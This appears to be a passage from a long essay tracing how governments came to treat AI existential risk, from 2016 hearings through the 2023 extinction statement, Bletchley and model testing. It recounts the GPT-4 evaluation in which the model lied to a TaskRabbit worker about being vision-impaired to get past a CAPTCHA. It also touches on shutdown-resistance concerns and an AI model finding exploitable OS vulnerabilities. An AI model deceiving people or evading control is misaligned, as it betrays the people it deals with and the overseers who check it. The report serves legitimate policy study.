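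This is the closest thing to an early comparison of the two framings, because the same officials considered two versions of a similar worry in the same document. They decided that the extinction scenario should have little influence on policy, and they based a formal recommendation on the cleaning-robot version. Framing was probably part of the reason, but the two also differed in other ways. The cleaning-robot example came from machine-learning researchers at leading laboratories, whereas the council associated the extinction scenario with novelists and industry leaders. The robot's problems also seemed near-term, and the remedy was more engineering work, which a science council could easily support.

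The cleaning robot persuaded the council because it was a more familiar sort of machine than Bostrom's paper-clip maker and threatened damage of a kind that safety engineers already dealt with. Both machines were imaginary, so the council was not relying on test results. Although the council treated the cleaning robot as an ordinary engineering problem, elsewhere in the report it gave a robot that could do all the routine housework as well as a person as an example of a milestone towards the distant prospect of general AI.

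"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a more modest framing that led people to take safety research seriously, but it didn't make catastrophe any more credible. An official could accept all five of the paper's problems and still think human extinction absurd, because none of its examples suggested that AI could cause it.

At the workshops, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that because AI systems were so opaque, the best protection was to list every bad outcome one could think of and write a test for each. The council illustrated the need with a photo-captioning program that was accurate on a high percentage of photos but labelled some dark-skinned people's faces "gorilla". Andrew Critch of MIRI made nearly the opposite case in his submission, which MIRI reprints. He wrote that machine-learning researchers were used to building something and seeing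 what happened, which was useful for the time being but the wrong way to approach a superintelligent machine. He wanted a theory that people could apply before switching one on, even for testing. Moore's method can catch only failures that somebody has thought of, while Critch's theory did not exist yet and there was no superintelligent machine to check it against.

### Who argued what

MIRI chose its extracts from 161 responses and warned that it had left out important nuance, so the extracts show who used which arguments but not how opinion was divided.

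The strongest dismissal came from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, whose respondent wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs" and that without a quantifiable risk officials should avoid alarming language. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assumed that machines could become sentient, which the advocates were not claiming. Soares had written in his submission that the danger was a system that pursued its programmed goals "all too well", and that researchers' worries had little to do with the rebellions in Hollywood films.

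The professional bodies had more influence. The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) complained that the media gave space to "celebrity non-experts", and wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It criticized exaggerated optimism just as strongly, because this could lead people to use AI carelessly where it was likely to fail.

In its submission, the AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. It also called for urgent research on safety, proposed a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of AI decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. In the published extracts, the sceptical AAAI was more open to restrictions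 than MIRI, which recommended against broad regulation. A group's level of alarm about the future did not determine how much it wanted from the government.

Advocates had also begun to change how they presented the risk. Two of the four topics from Bostrom's institute, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in *Concrete Problems*. The other two were teaching machines to infer what people want and "interruptibility", which means designing an algorithm with no incentive to resist human interference. The published extract calls these topics "shovel ready" and doesn't mention extinction. One of the most ominous passages in MIRI's selection came from Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

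### A hearing in the House of Commons

On 24 May 2016, British MPs heard several versions of the worry about superintelligence in a single session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), opens with the chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoting Musk on "summoning the demon" and asking how close such technology was. Nick Jennings, who spoke for a Royal Society working group, replied that AI of the kind seen in films was extremely far off.

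Jim Dowd MP then asked whether the public feared that "we are creating an entity" that people might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, called such fears understandable and talked about regulation and the accident rates of driverless cars in California. When Dowd asked more narrowly how anyone could make sure that a system that learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended, the witnesses engaged with the question. Stephen Muggleton, representing the AAAI, wanted methods for finding exactly where a learning system had failed. Jennings said that engineers could prove certain things about fixed software, but that in general "we do not really know how to do" this for adaptive systems.

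A few minutes later Graham Stringer MP apologised and asked what he called the "Terminator" question, whether AI could get out of control as in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied that going too far down "the sci-fi route" would distract from jobs and growth. Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime. When Stringer pressed them about the more distant future, Nelson said that good regulation would prevent such scenarios, and nobody asked how. Blackwood closed the session with a joke about being drawn back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

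The film made the question easier to brush off, but Dowd's first question didn't mention a film and got little better answers. The witnesses became specific only when he asked about a technical property that they could connect to their own work. Jennings conceded an important part of the advocates' case, that nobody knew how to guarantee the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning. Neither he nor the MPs treated this as alarming.

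The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. He told the MPs that in several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. This was hard to reconcile with Jennings's assurance about everyone's lifetime. Blackwood then asked what legislators should think about in practice. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions, and that legislators should not try to create them. He said they should write today's rules to keep working even if the technology became much more powerful.

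He was also asked whether it was too early even for research. He said it would be for most technologies, because it is easier to study something that exists, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme. The caution in his answers probably made them more believable, but it left a committee with very little to recommend.

### What the MPs did with it

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) began by complaining that the government had been unable to supply a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It then quoted the warning by Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee neither endorsed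 nor rejected the warning, and its eight conclusions and recommendations don't mention superintelligence.

Like officials in Washington, the committee was more receptive to the engineering version. Its chapter on ethical and legal issues cited *Concrete Problems* and reported that Google DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. Bostrom's institute described the same problem to the White House as interruptibility. The problem comes directly from the argument from theory, but the committee presented it as a matter of checking that software works as intended.

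The MPs also respected the researchers who studied existential risk. They quoted Cotton-Barratt on the reasoning of a program that played the board game Go, on the privacy of medical records and on who should help to govern AI. They cited his institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as evidence that Britain led the world in thinking about the implications of AI. These institutes and two allied organisations had jointly suggested a commission like Baroness Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The innovation charity Nesta had proposed something similar, and the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission would advise, among other things, on any regulation of AI needed to set "limits to its progression", but the final text didn't explain why such limits might be necessary.

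### The Lords and the "mundane" risks

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses for its report *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The preceding sentence in the report describes many of the hopes and fears about AI as out of step with reality. The committee was trying to temper both, though people tend to remember the passage as a dismissal of the danger.

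The committee's main factual premise was that there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence. It cited one written submission for this, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, and used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise. It also had in mind that AI had disappointed British officials before. In 1973 a review by Sir James Lighthill was deeply critical of much basic AI research and doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if ever. In the 1980s the Alvey Programme spent £350 million on computing research that included AI, and failed in its central aim of making British firms more competitive. The committee concluded that excitement about AI comes and goes, and advised caution, which made any prediction of superintelligence harder to credit, whatever the argument for it.

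Many witnesses blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting for the public's fears. Some added that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems. Such witnesses also worried that AI might meet the public hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s and 2000s, and wanted more positive coverage. This gave them another reason to play down the most frightening scenario, though they may still have been right about the distraction.

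Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times told the peers that an article with robots or artificial intelligence in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. Editors therefore had a reason to run alarming stories whether or not they believed them, and officials who knew this had a reason to discount what they read. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media, but held AI researchers ultimately responsible and asked why they were not helping journalists find better stories.

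The institutes that studied existential risk had more influence on the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence when they wrote about crime. The committee's report opens with an imagined day in the near future, in which a fraudulent email copies a partner's writing style. This example came from a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose publishers included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI. In their summary, the peers urged researchers to be alert to such misuse and asked funding bodies to require applicants to show that they had considered it. A warning about fraud was much easier to believe than one about superintelligence, since fraudulent emails already existed.

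More down-to-earth risks didn't lead to a law either. The Lords thought regulation specific to AI was "not appropriate at this stage", and the Commons committee had found it too soon for sector-wide rules, even though both had just described bias, opaque decisions and threats to privacy that were already happening. Because their reluctance to regulate extended well beyond superintelligence, the way advocates framed the extinction argument can't fully explain its poor reception. The peers recommended a global summit to agree on international norms for AI, five years before the one at Bletchley Park. Their House returned to superintelligence in a debate in January 2026.

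### Science fiction as a risk in itself

The argument about superintelligence has been associated with science fiction since it was first made. In his submission to the White House, reprinted by MIRI, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalled an early paper in which I. J. Good tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100 thousand million pounds to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be an enormous loss. He knew that this might seem fanciful, but insisted that the questions were "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction".

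In 2020 Andrew Critch, who had earlier asked the White House for a theory of superintelligent machines, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) with David Krueger. ARCHES counts impaired discussion of existential safety as a risk in itself, and names the subject's association with science fiction as one cause. If researchers and officials avoid a subject because it sounds foolish, they may fail to prepare for a danger they could have dealt with. The same would be true of any danger that resembled a film, so the point gives no reason to think that the danger from superintelligence is real. But official silence before 2023 is poor evidence that anyone had examined the argument and found it wrong.

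## Why did governments start naming extinction in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. By the end of October 2023, the head of the United Nations, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had each repeated a one-sentence warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Five years earlier, a committee of British peers had called the real risks of AI "far more mundane". Campaigners had published fuller arguments only weeks before the one-sentence warning appeared, but those drew more criticism.

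### A letter, an article and a press briefing

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was the best known of the fuller texts. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009.

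The letter combined several worries in under two pages. The signatories asked whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". One footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's six premises alongside a well-known paper on the present harms of language models. The signatories cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that the point had come.

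Besides the pause, the open letter called for measures including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that signing didn't mean agreeing with all of it. The letter had leaked before publication, and people had maliciously added false names.

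Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought a six-month pause was far too little. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent them. He argued that policymakers would agree only if they realised that carrying on as usual would kill their own children.

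Both texts came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March, according to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Peter Doocy of Fox News began with the letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI and asking whether it would. Jean-Pierre gave a routine policy answer, citing the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and a "comprehensive process" that was under way.

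Doocy then quoted a MIRI expert who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did she. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre again referred to the comprehensive process. The next reporter wanted to ask about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist detained in Russia, and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

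The same reporter had put two warnings about AI to the same official within a couple of minutes, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons available, though still an imperfect one. The letter had a thousand signatories, while Yudkowsky's article had only his name on it. Doocy was also trying to be entertaining, and Jean-Pierre first remarked on his delivery, so some of the laughter was probably a response to him. She did say that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". Press accounts were less informative. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described questions about a "looming robot apocalypse". The Independent confused Yudkowsky's article with a letter that MIRI had not written, reporting that the White House had seen the letter "from the institute".

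Five days later President Biden held a meeting about AI. The White House said at the *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) on 4 April that the meeting would cover risks and opportunities for individuals, society and national security, and that Biden would again ask Congress for a law to protect children's privacy.

### Hinton leaves Google and Altman goes to the Senate

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google over his fears about AI. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that led to the AI boom of the 2010s. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that he was then the most cited researcher in computer science. Critics in 2015 had objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, but that objection did not apply to Hinton.

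Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a synthetic version of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. According to Tech Brew (2023), he said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and that he did not want it to fail again. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, also testified (Hendrix, 2023).

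Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Courthouse News reports that Blumenthal considered the displacement of millions of workers perhaps "the biggest nightmare". Altman replied that AI would affect jobs but that he was very optimistic about future ones (CNN, 2023). He was vague about his own worst fears. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI* (Fox News, 2023) reports that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and said this could happen in many ways.

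Altman's policy proposal was more definite. He supported licences and tests for models above a set level of capability. Although he had written about the end of humanity and wanted the government to license his industry, his conversation with the senators still settled on employment, fakes and the lessons of social media. Two weeks later, he signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

### Twenty-two words

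The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* on 30 May 2023. The statement was a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names. It arranged its list of notable signatories by credential, including the writers of the standard textbook on AI, three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists and a former president of Estonia. The centre itself pointed out that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

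A short preamble explained why the statement was so brief, though DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement also aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, as quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers may worry in private but keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to laugh. If they all sign one public list, they can see that others share the worry, and so can officials who were unsure whether it was respectable. An announcement of the *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of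 moving the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme.

For this purpose an argument would have got in the way. The statement doesn't mention a singularity, an intelligence explosion or even a superintelligence. Someone who expected a machine to seize power could sign it next to someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. The texts of 2023 differ a good deal in this respect:

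| Text | Worst outcome named | Reason given | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Loss of control of civilisation | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control | A pause of at least six months |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March | Death of everyone on Earth | Nobody is ready to control a superhuman AI | An indefinite worldwide halt |
| Extinction statement, May | Extinction | None | That the risk be a global priority |
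| Bletchley declaration, November | "Catastrophic" harm | Nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do | Research, testing and further summits |

The statement gave no reason for its claim and relied on its signatures and its comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison was a good choice because governments already had departments, budgets and treaties for both. But pandemics had killed people many times, and nuclear weapons had existed for almost eight decades, so officials could believe in those dangers without trusting anyone's forecast about a machine that did not exist. The comparison gave AI risk some of the same credibility.

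People also made the Center for AI Safety's statement stronger as they repeated it. The statement compares priorities, and a government can make two dangers priorities without thinking them equally likely or equally bad. The headline of the center's own press release already went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

### How leaders used the sentence

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded on 12 June. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he said that the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and loudest from the people who had designed it. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and that "we must take those warnings seriously". The experts' statement had called for AI risk to be a priority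 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres left out pandemics and compared the threats themselves.

Guterres was careful to say whose warning it was, but the headline and opening sentence of Massoud (2023), *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, presented the view as Guterres's own. The headline also revealed little about the occasion, a press conference he had called to present proposals on disinformation and online hatred. Immediately after mentioning the warning, he said that generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was "already doing to our world".

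Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, attributing it to hundreds of leading "AI developers, academics and experts". She then asked for a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, which she had promised before ChatGPT was released. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. Yudkowsky had wanted to stop large training runs, but nothing in the statement ruled them out, and von der Leyen offered to help with new ones a few minutes after mentioning extinction.

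Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it word for word on 26 October. Of the three leaders, he came closest to giving an argument. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could completely lose control of AI, through the kind sometimes called superintelligence. He said that some experts thought this would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. But he argued that the damage would be immense if it did, and that leaders could not ignore a warning from so many of the companies developing AI.

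The reasoning is that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention, and that the people who build the technology say the chance is real. Sunak needed the second claim, because the first would apply to any imaginable catastrophe. Even so, he promised not to "rush to regulate", and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an institute to test AI models. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the quoted sentence in its headline as Sunak's own warning, and The Spectator Australia's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested calling him "Dr Doom".

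### What 28 countries agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak's summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported its joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Endorsement by both China and the United States was a considerable achievement, given that the White House press corps had laughed at the subject in March.

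The words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. The governments that signed it agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic description of the worry that machines will pursue the wrong goal. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also called bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content critically important.

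A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* wrote that the declaration did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or human extinction, but still gave the wording "maybe B+" and thought the list of countries very good. The summit also led to a report on the state of the science. The British government told Parliament that Bengio would lead it, and it became the international report on AI safety.

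A speech commits only one leader to taking other people's warning seriously. The declaration is a stricter measure of what governments accepted in 2023, because 28 of them agreed to its wording. They jointly accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe and that controlling it was part of the problem, but not that it could end the human race.

### ChatGPT, famous names or a short sentence?

ChatGPT explains why governments acted in 2023 better than it explains why they named extinction. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), Guterres said that he, like everyone there, had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI. Once officials had used a machine that wrote fluent prose, they were less likely to accept the 2018 assurance that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. But the worries that ChatGPT itself produced, as traced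 by Fortune (2023), began with cheating on homework and spread to falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Blumenthal's came from the same list. ChatGPT had also been available for four months when people in the briefing room laughed at Doocy's question. Experience with ChatGPT got AI onto the agenda and probably made warnings of every kind easier to believe, but something else has to explain why leaders chose the warning about extinction.

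The identity of the signatories is a more likely explanation. All three leaders said who had given the warning, and all three mentioned developers. Bengio, Russell and thousands of others had signed the pause letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not. When people who profit from a product say that it might kill everyone, they seem to be speaking against their own interest, which makes them more believable. Critics have since argued that the warnings served the companies' interests. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that they diverted attention from present harms. Governments also had a practical reason to listen because, as Fisher and Severini point out, they could not regulate advanced AI without the cooperation of the companies building it.

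The statement's brevity also helped. Von der Leyen and Sunak could read it out in full in a few seconds, and no speechwriter had to decide what to cut. But brevity alone wasn't enough, since "literally everyone on Earth will die" is only six words long and it got the laugh. The statement also asked for almost nothing. A government could accept or refuse a six-month pause, and accepting would have set it against its own technology industry. It could call extinction a priority without changing its existing plans.

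These explanations overlap, and three speeches are too few to separate them. The statement's brevity helped attract signatories because it gave them little to disagree with, and ChatGPT's success made senators want to hear from Altman. The most plausible reading is that who signed mattered most, and the wording did not detract from that. British MPs had quoted a warning by Hawking, Russell and others in 2016, but it led to no recommendation about superintelligence. By 2023, the warning came from the people who had built ChatGPT, which was already widely used.

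### Deferring to experts who disagreed

Politicians normally rely on expert testimony. Ministers, for example, don't check epidemiologists' work before they buy vaccines. Fisher and Severini, who work in Georgetown University's government department and examine the debate historically, argue that the problem was that leaders deferred to a deeply divided community of experts. Guterres presented the statement as the uniform assessment of scientists, but AI experts disagreed about whether AGI would be a threat or a blessing and, more basically, about whether AI was on course to transform society at all.

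Fisher and Severini also doubt that technical knowledge can settle the second disagreement. AGI was still hypothetical, so someone who understood existing models in detail did not necessarily know what it would be like. They trace the rival views to beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said that he was "mildly depressed". If he was right, his citations are less informative to an official than they seem.

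The criticism fits Guterres better than Sunak, who told his audience that experts disagreed. And if nobody's expertise settles the question, officials have no more reason to defer to the people who say there is no danger than to those who signed.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, drawn from a September 2024 search of two academic databases. They found the literature fragmented, with bold claims that were often unsubstantiated. Many papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, which the theoretical argument for the risk doesn't require. The reviewers think that well-known scientists gave the subject "considerable legitimacy and media attention" that the literature had not earned.

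This result comes partly from their method, a search limited to peer-reviewed journals. As they acknowledge, books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate, so the search left out much of the most careful work along with the worst. Still, a civil servant in 2023 who wanted to know what research supported the statement would have found no settled body of published work to give a minister.

Relying on the signatories' reputations also had a drawback for the advocates. An official who believes a warning because of who signed it has a reason to stop believing it when the signatories fall out or turn out to have their own interests at stake. And without an explanation of how AI could cause extinction, the official cannot tell which policies would reduce the danger. Testing models, licensing companies and lending supercomputers to start-ups can all be presented as responses to the same 22-word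 statement.

### The Carnegie objection, and the cost of waiting

The day after von der Leyen's speech, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), which warned against taking this talk too seriously. O'Shaughnessy wrote that nobody could conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence would one day exist, and compared the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. He criticized leaders for not appreciating how many uncertain assumptions they were accepting.

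The first assumption was that developers would keep getting better systems by using more data and computing power, but high-quality text might run out and the costs might become unsustainable. The second was that the current method could overcome its flaws. Models still invented basic facts and coped badly with unfamiliar events, and many computer scientists thought that reliable systems would need a fundamental breakthrough. The third was that brilliance at some tasks leads to general intelligence. The disappointing record of self-driving cars gave him reason to doubt this.

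These were fair doubts in September 2023. The first has aged worst, because models went on improving quickly.

The argument about policy depends less on the forecasts. O'Shaughnessy saw a risk that concern about superintelligence would use up attention and political capital that officials needed for existing problems. His main example was Altman's testimony. Altman won praise from both parties for his frankness while brushing off questions about privacy and copyright and proposing a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today". Similarly, the voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies applied only to future models more powerful than any then available.

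He also worried that a government expecting superintelligence soon might take greater risks in restricting China's access to computer chips, or require a licence to train an advanced model, which large companies could afford far more easily than small ones. If AI became a matter of national security, he thought, officials would discuss it in places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups are not represented.

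Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already given the advocates' answer when he released the statement. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was "not too early" to set up institutions so that AI did not catch people off guard. O'Shaughnessy was willing to change his mind if evidence emerged that superintelligence was more than science fiction. But the decisive evidence might be a superintelligent system itself. If governments need several years to train inspectors and negotiate agreements but get only one year's notice, they will be late if they wait for proof.

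That answer justifies preparing only for plausible dangers, and O'Shaughnessy thought the advocates had not shown that theirs was plausible. It also supports some measures better than others. Paying experts to examine new models costs a government little and is useful even if superintelligence never arrives, because the same people can check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A compulsory licence before training is much harder to defend this way. O'Shaughnessy's examples of steep costs were licences and chip restrictions, whereas the governments at Bletchley had agreed on research and testing.

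## How did tests of AI models become evidence for policy?

Testing was one of the few things that all the governments at Bletchley Park could support. A capability evaluation leads from a worry to a decision in six steps:

1. Testers name a harm, for example that someone with little skill uses a model to break into a bank.
2. They choose tasks that stand for the harm. They can't attack a real bank, so they build a practice network or collect software with known flaws.
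3. They try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They give it tools, time and repeated attempts, and may use a version without safeguards, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless.
4. They compare the result with a baseline, such as how long a skilled person takes or how an earlier model did.
5. They check it against a capability threshold, a level at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards apply.
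6. Someone makes the decision that depends on the result, such as delaying a release.

The most famous early test got about halfway down this list.

### The worker and the picture puzzle

In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one exercise the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, with a laugh, whether it was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker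 solved the puzzle.

Vice reported in a headline that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker by pretending to be a vision-impaired human. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later found from ARC's fuller account that people had done much of the hiring. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions. A researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit. Overall, GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources in these preliminary tests, which made a less dramatic story.

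The model did compose the lie, which was worth knowing, but a single exchange can't show how often a model would lie. OpenAI gave no human baseline and had published no threshold that would have delayed the release, so an official who read about the test in a newspaper learned something unsettling but had no action to take in response.

### Institutes, an order and company rulebooks

In October 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an institute that gave Britain its own testers of AI models. Within days, the Biden administration announced an American counterpart (both have since changed their names). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the American body reached voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

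President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also covered privacy, discrimination and jobs, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Its important provision for testing required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release the model. The order's definition of the models it targeted included those that could help non-experts make weapons and those that could evade human control through deception. The concern about evading control came from the argument from theory, and it now appeared in an American legal text as something to test for. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

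Companies wrote the thresholds for dangerous AI abilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Mengesha (2026) compares the three in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company named levels of dangerous ability, promised early-warning tests, and committed to holding back a model that reached a level without the required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

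These promises have an "if-then" form, which avoids the argument over forecasts that had stalled officials since 2016. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a novice build a weapon can accept a rule about models that do, because they expect the rule never to apply. Their weakness is that the company making the promises can also change them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that relies less on whether a model has crossed a given line and more on an overall judgement of risk.

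### Testing Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of what it could do in cyberattacks. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash or take over the machine, and few people can do both well.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model's ability to find security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability", and left it to work. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, and a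 final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The attack needed a number in an incoming message to be both lower than one value and higher than another, larger one. This was possible because the software's counter wraps round like a car's odometer, so a number about halfway round passed both checks.

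Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated company network it had built. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts.

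The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, gives these numbers some meaning:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
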